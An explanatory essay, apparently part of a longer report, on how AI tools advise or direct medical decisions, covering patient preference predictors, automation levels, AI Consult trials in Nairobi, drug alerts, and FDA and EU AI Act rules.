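In many countries, a surrogate deciding for a patient must follow the standard of substituted judgement rather than the surrogate's own wishes. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into the question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if still able to, and the rule that the surrogate should make that decision.

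Surrogates are often wrong about what the patient would choose. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 studies in which patients and surrogates separately answered questions about hypothetical treatments. The surrogates' answers matched the patients' 68% of the time. Some later papers describe surrogates as little better than chance. That seems too harsh a summary of the 68% figure, but it may be fair for the hardest cases, in which doctors can't say which treatment is better.

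*I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, reports that in earlier research, discussing a patient's wishes beforehand made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know them, but not clearly more accurate in predicting them. Surrogates whom the patient had formally appointed were no more accurate than others. This may be partly because people consult their own feelings. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News Alert, 2026) reports research suggesting that surrogates' own values and assumptions about life with dementia affect what they recommend for a relative who has it.

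### From population surveys to personal writings

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public which treatments they would want in various situations, and record facts about each person. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* lists age, gender, ethnicity, marital status, location, education, occupation and religion among the facts that correlate with treatment preferences. A statistical model would learn these correlations. Staff would then enter an unconscious patient's details and a possible treatment, and the model would estimate the probability that the patient would want it.

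If 70% of people like the patient would refuse a feeding tube, the model would predict a refusal. Even if the 70% is exactly right, the prediction will be wrong for three in ten such patients, and nobody can tell from the survey which ones.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed using the patient's own words instead. It describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue tube feeding. A population model might predict that most young women like her would refuse it. The personalised predictor would be a language model with extra training (fine-tuning) on S's emails, social media posts, medical records and any answers she had given to questions about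 treatment. It might predict that S herself would probably want to continue.

The personalised version would also estimate how sure she was and how she would want others to decide for her, including how much say her family should have. Earp and colleagues would ideally get the patient's permission in advance, and otherwise the surrogate's.

### Do the predictors work?

Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues built the first predictor to use machine learning, although Starke and Jox had earlier criticised the personalised proposal. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), they used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information probably found in a medical record, and a third used more about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate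 than the participants' own partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

A program can score well on a yes-or-no question without knowing anything about the person. If 65% of people want resuscitation, always answering "yes" will be right 65% of the time. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found this problem in a test of language models that imitated individual survey participants. The researchers measured each method against how accurately people reproduced their own earlier answers. The language model reached 89.0% of that level, but predicting the average answer to each question reached 92.6%. The survey was not about end-of-life care, but a personalised predictor should also have to beat the average answer, because its purpose is to tell one patient from another.

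In Sim, Quek and colleagues' *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people in Singapore each trained an agent running on GPT-4o to act as their proxy. They considered five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and agreed with the agent's choice about resuscitation 86.7% of the time. They had told the agent their preferences in the same session, so its task was much easier than working out someone's wishes from old emails. Six of the 15 could not name a person they trusted to decide for them, and for such people even a mediocre predictor may be better than a stranger.

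No test of the full proposal has appeared yet. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that they are still working on a prototype. Belanger (2025) reported in the Ars Technica article *Should an AI copy of you help decide* that no hospital had used an AI surrogate as of October 2025.

### Should it guide a family or overrule them?

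The argument for overruling a family is that if surrogates are supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, and a program does this more accurately, letting relatives override it will leave more patients with treatment they didn't want. A prediction could also spare relatives some of the guilt of deciding alone and give S's husband and parents something to consult besides each other.

Predictors are not yet accurate enough to justify going that far. Suppose a family is right 68% of the time, a predictor is right 70.6% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree about resuscitation, the predictor will be right only 53% of the time, so overruling the family would be little better than tossing a coin. When they agree, which happens in 57% of cases, they will be right about 84% of the time. A prediction is therefore much more useful for reassuring a family than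 for overruling one. If a future predictor were right 90% of the time, it would be right in about 81% of disagreements, and the family would need a good reason to reject its prediction.

Most proposals limit the predictor to guidance, and Earp and colleagues want it to support a discussion between surrogates and clinicians. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* doubts that its role would remain advisory. Courts give priority to what the patient would have wanted, so a clinical team might feel legally bound by a tool's prediction of those wishes. A clear number would also appeal to a family facing an agonising decision. Relatives at a deathbed are less able to resist such a prediction than a nurse is to resist a sepsis alert.

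Relatives may also deserve a say for reasons unrelated to accuracy. They will live with the decision, and some ethicists think their well-being should count in its own right. Many patients would agree. A man may want his wife to decide even if she sometimes guesses wrong, because he trusts her or because he doesn't want a program to contradict her. Earp and colleagues reply that the personalised predictor would estimate this preference too. But the program would then be predicting whether the patient would have wanted to rely on it. A doctor could settle that far more convincingly by asking him while he can still answer.

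The data may also be out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which roughly 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. People who once said they would rather die than use a wheelchair sometimes find they enjoy life in one. A fair reply is that relatives can't predict such changes either, and that patients could exclude old material from the training data. But a daughter who visited last week may know that her father has changed his mind, while his emails are mostly from before he was ill.

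Medical records can also misrepresent what people want. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than White patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of cultural differences and partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. A model trained on those orders can't distinguish a patient who wants every possible treatment from one who didn't sign for fear of getting worse care.

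The most basic objection is that predicting what S would choose is not the same as S choosing. Critics of Rid and Wendler's proposal argued that respecting S means deciding on the basis of her own reasons, which don't include her age and postcode. The personalised version partly answers this by using what she wrote. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies that S's family can read anything relevant she wrote for themselves, in context, and that if she wrote nothing relevant, the model will rely on what people in general want and word it to sound like her.

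The dilemma is strongest when the evidence is a single clear statement. But a person's views may be scattered across thousands of messages, none of them decisive, and relatives lack the time and the detachment to read them all. Even then, software that shows the family the relevant passages would be safer than software that gives them only a verdict. If the software finds no such passages, the family will know that any prediction rests on other people's preferences.

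Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that would answer the objection more directly. While a person is still well, the predictor could draft an advance directive (written instructions about future treatment) for them to correct and approve. The directive would be the person's own choice, and the family could follow it without trusting the predictor. But this would help only people who had approved a directive before they fell ill, and S, at 26, might well not have done so.

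## How can a system be designed to advise rather than command?

Software that predicts what an unconscious patient would have wanted can give the family a verdict, or it can show them what the patient wrote and let them decide. Designers of other medical software face a similar choice, with many positions in between. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, set out ten levels:

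1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts, then tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
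10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

Levels 2 and 3 are advisory, and the system is autonomous from level 6 upwards. At levels 4 and 5, the suggestion may be advice or a directive, depending on whether the organisation expects staff to follow it.

### One sepsis tool at four levels

Suppose a sepsis model gives a high score to a patient with failing kidneys, for whom intravenous fluids would be dangerous. The nurse has to do something different at each level to protect the patient, even though the score is the same.

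| Level | What the software does | What the nurse must do to prevent the fluids | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Lists blood tests, fluids and a doctor's review | Choose something else | No fluids |
| 5 | Prepares an order for fluids | Decline to approve it | No fluids |
| 6 | Starts fluids in ten minutes | Veto it in time | Fluids |
| 7 | Starts fluids and sends a message | Read the message and stop the pump | Fluids |

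The biggest change is between levels 5 and 6, because at level 6 no response counts as approval. At Michigan Medicine, about 12% of the patients flagged by Epic's first sepsis model had sepsis, or roughly one in eight. Suppose staff were too busy to respond to ten of every hundred alerts. At level 5, roughly one patient with sepsis would wait for fluids. At level 6, that patient would get them on time, but so would about nine patients without sepsis, without anyone checking whether their hearts and kidneys could cope. Moving to level 6 would make sense only if one delayed treatment did more harm than about seven unnecessary ones.

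Parasuraman and colleagues also divided a task into four stages: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be automated to a different level. Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse, objected to an alert that automated the collection and analysis, while the hospital's written protocol determined the action. Anyone rating the software alone would have placed it low on the scale for decisions, but a nurse on the ward would have placed it much higher.

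### One option or several

A system that offers several treatments leaves more of the choice to the doctor than one that offers a single treatment. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests software that sets out a main treatment, the alternatives, the conditions for using each, and what to do if a test result changes the assessment. One patient was a 68-year-old whose cancer had probably returned and who already depended on oxygen because of another lung disease. The software put cautious local radiotherapy first, listed a stronger treatment as an option if the lungs could tolerate it, and named palliative care as the fallback.

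In the study, 250 physicians each wrote treatment plans for nine cases. They worked alone on three cases, could search a medical knowledge base for three, and had the software for the other three. Specialists had listed what a good plan for each case should contain. On a scale of 0 to 100, the plans averaged 53 without help, 61 with the search tool and 66 with the software. The largest gains were in describing alternative treatments and the conditions for using them.

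These were written cases, and physicians earned points for spelling out the kind of alternatives the software had just shown them. No group saw only one recommendation, so the study can't show whether a list makes doctors less likely to follow a wrong answer. That seems plausible, because a doctor with three options has to compare them. But a list also takes longer to read, and doctors may still rely mostly on the first item.

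### A finding or an order

A system can present the same output as a description ("possible sepsis: low blood pressure, fast pulse") or as an instruction ("start fluids"). Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the Impact of Biased Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Decision-Making*, tested this difference with 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Participants read summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. Some saw advice from a language model that the researchers had deliberately biased against Black and Muslim men.

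Both clinicians and non-clinicians tended to follow the biased model when it recommended calling the police, although participants' choices were unbiased without the model. When it only flagged a risk of violence, their choices stayed unbiased. The flag carried much the same information, but participants still had to decide what to do.

A finding probably also influences people less than an instruction does when the machine is right, though this experiment did not test that. Weaker influence would be a serious drawback in a defibrillator, whose user does not know what to do about a heart rhythm, but less of a problem for a nurse who hears "possible sepsis" and knows what to look for.

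Suchi Saria, who directs a machine learning and healthcare laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American that a tool should identify the signals that triggered an alert and not just show a score. Explanations have a poor record of helping clinicians spot wrong advice, but a nurse can at least check a named signal at the bedside. If low blood pressure triggered the alert, for example, she can find out in a minute whether the cuff has slipped.

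### Admitting doubt

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, because they accepted fewer of its mistakes, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

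The phrase is useful only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Chatbots' routine advice to see a professional does not meet this condition.

A system can also abstain, giving no answer when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a model is right in 95% of 80 easy cases and 60% of 20 hard ones, for a total of 88 out of 100. If it leaves the hard cases to a doctor who gets 75% of them right, the total rises to 91. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) built a system called CoDoC that learns from past cases when to use an AI's reading of a scan and when to leave it to clinicians. On past records from British breast screening, it would have cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers. Nobody used it on patients in that study, and a doctor who receives only the hard cases may behave differently from one who reads everything.

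When a system abstains, its screen should also look different from when it finds nothing wrong. A busy doctor may take a blank screen to mean that the scan is normal.

### Asking for the person's answer first

An answer-first design hides the machine's advice until the person has committed to an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared this design with two others meant to make people think, a 30-second wait for the advice and a button that people had to click to see it. The 199 participants chose ingredients to lower the carbohydrates in a meal. As a group, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing the advice with an explanation straight away. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more.

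Committing to an answer can also make people stubborn. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded an answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. In the GPT-4 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with the model than with ordinary resources, whether the model's opinion or their own came first.

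Answer-first designs let the hospital see what clinicians would have done without the system's advice. It can then calculate how often they follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, as researchers do in experiments. These designs seem most worthwhile for decisions that are rare, serious and not urgent.

### An alert that almost blocked the order

Clinicians ignore many drug warnings, especially ones that seem inconsequential, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary from a US government health agency. UCSF's staff showed this "alert fatigue" when they clicked past the warning about 38½ tablets. A hospital can respond by making warnings harder to dismiss. Clinicians can click past a soft alert, but a hard stop blocks the order.

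Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert just short of a hard stop in a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. The alert, which used a fixed rule rather than AI, was meant to stop clinicians from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in UCSF's tablets, because the combination can cause dangerous bleeding. Clinicians who still wanted to prescribe both drugs had to take an extra step, typically ringing the pharmacy.

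The alert worked. Clinicians who received it did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 111 of 194 cases (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the comparison group, which followed the hospitals' standard practice.

But after six months the university's review board stopped the trial because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, the antibiotic in two cases and warfarin in the other two. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, announced that none of them came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people".

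Clinicians who saw the near hard stop dropped 111 orders. At the comparison group's rate, they would have dropped about 26, so the alert prevented about 85 risky orders. It also delayed four necessary treatments. If one in ten of the prevented orders would have led to a serious bleed (an invented figure), the alert prevented eight or nine bleeds, and many doctors would accept four delays in exchange. If the true figure was one in 100, it prevented about one. The trial's main result counts orders, not bleeds, so it doesn't show whether the benefit justified the delays.

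A hard stop is easier to justify when no patient could need the order. No patient needs a 38½-tablet dose of that antibiotic, so blocking it at UCSF would not have delayed anyone's treatment. Prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic is usually a bad idea but sometimes appropriate, and for such orders clinicians need a quick way to override the alert at any hour.

### Traffic lights in Nairobi

Vyonne Njeri, who treats patients at a Penda Health clinic in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A message in a yellow box on her screen prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She listened and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) quotes her as saying she would otherwise have sent him home. The message prompted her to examine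 the boy but contained no instructions for treating him.

The box came from AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes. Penda's clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship, and often have no specialist to ask. They had used an earlier version in only about 60% of visits, because they had to click a button to run it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda redesigned the tool to run in the background.

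When a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, the software checks the notes so far. A green tick means it found no problem. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can read or ignore. Red means a possible danger and opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can then leave the notes unchanged. The clinician therefore writes down an answer before seeing the advice, without an extra step. A 30-second wait at each of the five fields that trigger a check would have taken two and a half minutes of a typical 11-minute visit.

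The timing of the check mattered a good deal. Penda first ran it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The team also chose a fast model over slower reasoning models, because even good advice is of little use after the decision. They added the green tick late in the process because clinicians had been waiting in case a warning was coming.

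The team also had to decide which concerns were serious enough to interrupt a visit with a red alert. In early tests, the software raised too many red alerts over gaps in the patient's history, so the team relaxed that threshold but kept red alerts for missing vital signs. Even so, when the first study began, the first check in at least one category came back red in 45% of the visits where clinicians had the tool. By the end, this had fallen to 35%, apparently because clinicians had learned to avoid the usual mistakes.

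### Did the patients benefit?

The first study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to AI Consult, and outside physicians rated the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which group they came from. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

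These figures need some caution because pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, and because OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. After eight days, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed this with a cluster-randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers and assigned each patient to the group of the officer who saw them. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, emergency care and death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group.

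Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw count was slightly higher with the AI. The 23% comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians, in which the odds of failure with the AI were 0.77 times those in the comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, and one of them now estimates that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

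Clinicians wrote better notes when they had the tool, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians was more likely to find their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. The panel found no serious harm caused by the tool, which cost four cents per patient. But the trial was too small to rule out rare harms, and better notes don't show that patients' health improved.

### Making refusal easy and safe

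In the trial, the panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought their response was justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Even if all 284 were among the 805 cases in which clinicians departed from the advice, 521 of those departures (65%) would still be unjustified, so a design that lets clinicians refuse advice also allows many bad refusals.

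Penda had the same problem in the first study. During the first month, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then sped up the software, had respected colleagues coach the others, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Treatment errors had barely fallen in the first month, and most of the improvement came after these changes. Because Penda made the changes together, nobody can tell how much the comparisons between clinicians contributed.

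Ranking people by how often they leave an alert unresolved pressures them to obey, even if the software leaves every decision to them, and it counts good refusals against them. According to Korom and colleagues, raters found no diagnostic error in 54% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, though some of these alerts ran silently, so not every one was a refusal. Green lights were not fully reliable either, because raters found a diagnostic error in 21% of visits that ended with a green light for the diagnosis.

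A fairer system would record refusals and have a physician review a sample of them, as the panel did in the trial. The reviewer could then coach a clinician who keeps dismissing good advice, and correct the software when the clinician was right. If several nurses reject fluids because the patient is on dialysis, the hospital should make dialysis an exception in the protocol.

Refusing a system's advice should take no more effort than accepting it. Suppose a nurse gets 20 alerts in a shift and disagrees with half of them. If agreeing takes one click and refusing takes a two-minute written explanation, she would spend 20 minutes on refusals, and by the end of the shift she may agree just to save time. A short list of reasons to tick would give the hospital most of the same information.

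Neither these measures nor an "advisory" label on the screen would help much if managers punished staff for refusing, as naviHealth reportedly threatened to do. At Hart's hospital, a written rule letting any nurse pause a sepsis order until a doctor had seen the patient would probably have helped more than rewording the alert.

### Letting patients and families object

Penda's patients knew from the consent form that clinicians might have help from AI, but they never saw its output, so they could not have told the clinician that a yellow bell was right or that a red alert was based on a mistake in the notes.

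Patients can find mistakes in their medical records. Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*, surveyed 22,889 US patients who had read their doctors' notes. About one in five (21%) reported an error, and 42% of those thought it was serious. Patients may be wrong about some of these errors, and the survey did not involve AI. But software that uses the record will repeat its errors, so showing patients the facts behind a recommendation is a simple way to check for them.

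A patient may also accept the facts but object to the conclusion. They then need someone who has the power to change the decision and who answers in time. Martha's Rule provides such a person in English hospitals. An appeal that takes weeks is much less useful to a patient whose insurer will stop paying within days.

### When a patient refuses a dose

Patients can refuse too, so a system that looks after them needs a way to respond. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson designed such a system for a robot that reminds people to take their medicine. If someone refuses, the robot can accept the refusal, remind them again later or notify an overseer, such as a nurse, but it has no option to force the dose. UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot* describes the prototype, which ran on a robot called Nao.

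In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson give the robot three duties: to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Philosophers call these prima facie duties, meaning that each is binding unless a stronger one outweighs it. Anderson and Anderson score every possible action on each duty, positive if it fulfils the duty and negative if it violates it. Scores for harm and autonomy run from −1 to +1, and scores for benefit from −2 to +2.

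To decide whether to notify someone, the software subtracts the scores for not notifying from the scores for notifying. Call the differences *h* for preventing harm, *b* for benefit and *a* for autonomy. The robot notifies the overseer if any of these holds:

- *h* ≥ 1
- *b* ≥ 3
- *h* ≥ −1, *b* ≥ −3 and *a* ≥ −1

The Andersons gave a learning program cases in which ethicists agreed on the right action, and the program set these thresholds by finding a rule that fitted all of the cases.

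In the Andersons' example, a patient will come to some harm without the medicine. Not notifying the nurse scores −1 for harm and +1 for autonomy, while notifying the nurse scores +1 for harm and −1 for autonomy. Subtracting the first pair of scores from the second gives *h* = 1 − (−1) = 2 for harm and *a* = −1 − 1 = −2 for autonomy. Since *h* is at least 1, the robot notifies the nurse.

Now suppose the medicine only makes the patient a little more comfortable, so skipping it does no harm. If we invent benefit scores of +1 for notifying someone and −1 for not notifying anyone, then *h* = 0, *b* = 2 and *a* = −2. None of the three conditions holds, so the robot doesn't notify anyone.

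The scores change over time, so the robot may remind someone again. The Andersons imagine a care home resident who is busy talking and says he will take his medicine later. Little is at stake yet, so the robot accepts this and continues its rounds. Later, when a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in a lot of pain without the drug, the robot reminds him again. He ignores it. The robot explains why it can't accept another delay, gets no answer and goes to find a nurse.

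This is a fairly good model of a graded response. The robot starts with the mildest action and ends by bringing in a person, who can ask the man why he is refusing. It can also report which condition triggered its choice. But the story is a scenario and provides no trial evidence, and the result depends entirely on the scores. If the man refuses because the drug makes him sick, the robot can't take that into account until somebody enters it.

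The rule also contains a strong value judgement, because its first condition doesn't mention autonomy. A single degree of harm is enough to notify the nurse, however much the patient objects. That may be right for a heart drug, but many people would resent being reported when missing a dose only means a bad night. The care home could ask residents in advance which missed medicines they want the robot to report. The robot could then treat a refusal of any other medicine as final unless the doctor has marked it as dangerous to miss.

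## What does the law require of systems that advise, direct or decide?

In the United States, the FDA can require makers of medical devices, including some software, to show that their products are safe and effective, often before selling them. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some clinical decision support from the definition of a device, mainly software whose advice a clinician can check. The legal test therefore depends on much the same distinction as the design of these systems, between helping clinicians decide and deciding for them.

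### Four criteria for escaping device regulation

Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or repeated readings from a sensor.
2. It works with medical information that clinicians understand and accept, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a published guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations.
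4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The first two concern the software's inputs. A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose sensor is a pattern, so software that interprets those readings is a device even if its suggestions are modest.

The third criterion separates advice from command, so under the FDA's January 2026 guidance, software meets it by offering a list of options but not by giving one specific diagnosis or instruction. A risk score for a particular disease also fails because the FDA counts it as a specific diagnostic output.

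The FDA considers automation bias under the fourth criterion. It reasons that the bias grows when clinicians have no time to review the basis for a recommendation, so software for urgent decisions fails the criterion even if its explanations are clear.

### What changed from 2022

The FDA's January 2026 guidance replaced a 2022 version that called for software to offer a list of options. According to the law firm Covington, the 2022 version seemed to require several options even when only one made clinical sense. The FDA now exercises enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device rules, when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The software is still legally a device, and the FDA could change this policy without a new law.

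The FDA also moved time pressure from the third criterion to the fourth. Covington considers the overall approach to urgent decisions unchanged, but the move fits the new policy of enforcement discretion, which excuses software that fails only the third criterion. An urgent alert also fails the fourth, so it is not exempt even when there is only one sensible course of action.

The guidance contains no separate rule for AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) notes that the FDA still asks whether the clinician can understand the basis of a recommendation, whatever technique produced it.

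### A heart score, an urgent alert and a parent's app

| Tool | Criteria it fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year heart risk score for a doctor | Third | A device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules |
| Alert to a doctor about a heart attack in the next 24 hours | Third and fourth | A device under FDA oversight |
| App advising a parent whether a feverish child needs a doctor | Third, and fourth if the decision is urgent | A device, though another FDA policy may exempt it from enforcement |

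The first two rows follow the FDA's example of software that predicts cardiovascular events. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), also presented this example in a webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. They gave no time horizon for the exempt version, but a conventional ten-year score seems to fit. If its maker added genetic data with no established relevance to the prediction, the score would also fail the first two criteria and lose the exemption.

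The parent's app does not qualify for the exclusion, which covers only software for health professionals. It would still be a device even if it offered several options, explained each one and left the choice to the parent. Under other policies, the FDA does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk patient software, but Covington points out that the January guidance did not clarify how those policies apply to health chatbots and symptom checkers.

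One reason to treat patients differently from doctors is that volunteers who read GPT-3's medical answers could not tell the inaccurate ones from answers written by a doctor. But the rule can also make it harder to offer a careful tool to parents than a careless tool to doctors.

The FDA decides whether software is a medical device based on what its maker intends it to do. It lists a sepsis alert as a device, for example, because the alert supports an urgent decision. But the instruction to give fluids to Adam Hart's patient came from the hospital's own protocol, and the FDA's test does not cover hospital protocols.

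### Too strict or too lenient?

Companies complain that the FDA's limits are unclear. The agency has not defined "clinically appropriate", so developers have to guess when a single recommendation qualifies. It has not defined "time-critical" either, although its examples include a prediction for the next 24 hours.

*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, by the law firm Cooley, also criticizes the evidence. It argues that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper from an aerospace institute. The criticism of the footnote is fair, but the experiments with mammograms and ChatGPT have since shown that wrong advice can mislead clinicians. Cooley's objection about urgency is stronger, because experiments have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people more deferential. The FDA could defend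 its rule more simply by pointing out that a doctor with ten minutes can't repeat a blood test or ring a specialist.

The safety concern is that the FDA has become too lenient. The developer first judges that only one option is appropriate, and if the developer is wrong, clinicians will see a single wrong answer. In 2022 the FDA argued that people are more likely to accept a single output than one item from a list. But adding poor options to a list just to satisfy a regulator could also harm patients, and researchers have not yet established how much protection a list provides.

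Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups also want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. Doctors would still have a duty to notice a dialysis catheter, but no doctor can test a model on thousands of patients before using it.

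### When a conversation becomes an instruction

A chatbot is hard to fit into this test because it can start by explaining what causes chest pain and end by telling the user to stay at home. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a grid proposed in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. One axis has four levels of activity: giving non-directive information, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting autonomously. The other axis measures how much harm a wrong output could do.

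Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA places suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid. It places advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain high, even though the software only supplies words. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive, which is a sensible position because chatbots add such a line to nearly every answer about mental health treatment.

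The FDA is also considering the harms of both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals. A chatbot that sends everyone to hospital will rarely miss an emergency, but Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists the resulting harms as unnecessary care, strained resources, anxious patients and, over time, less trust.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using two axes but objects that the line between non-directive and directive output is "not self-evident". The Chamber wants objective criteria and worked examples. It also argues that software should not count as riskier merely because patients use it, since an app that prepares questions for a future appointment is much safer than one that recommends changing a dose today. That seems right, and the FDA could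 account for this by considering what happens between the output and the treatment.

None of this is law yet, and the FDA's discussion paper is not even draft guidance. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years.

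### Europe's human overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much, particularly when it gives recommendations for people to act on.

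Article 26 separately requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This duty may matter more than the warning about bias, because awareness is not enough. The physicians trained in AI in Pakistan still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. Clear authority would let a nurse pause an order she doubts.

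Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output, so an insulin pump can adjust a dose at 3am, provided that its design allows suitable oversight. The Act excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so a triage script like NHS Pathways would probably not be covered even if an EU country used it.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them. For uses that the Act lists individually, including emergency patient triage and health insurance pricing, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety assessments, such as many medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

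European data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. SCHUFA, the German agency that produced the score in the case, had argued that the lender made the decision. The court's reasoning could also apply to a health insurer whose staff nearly always followed a forecast, whatever the insurer called the forecast.

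### What must an insurer's human reviewer do?

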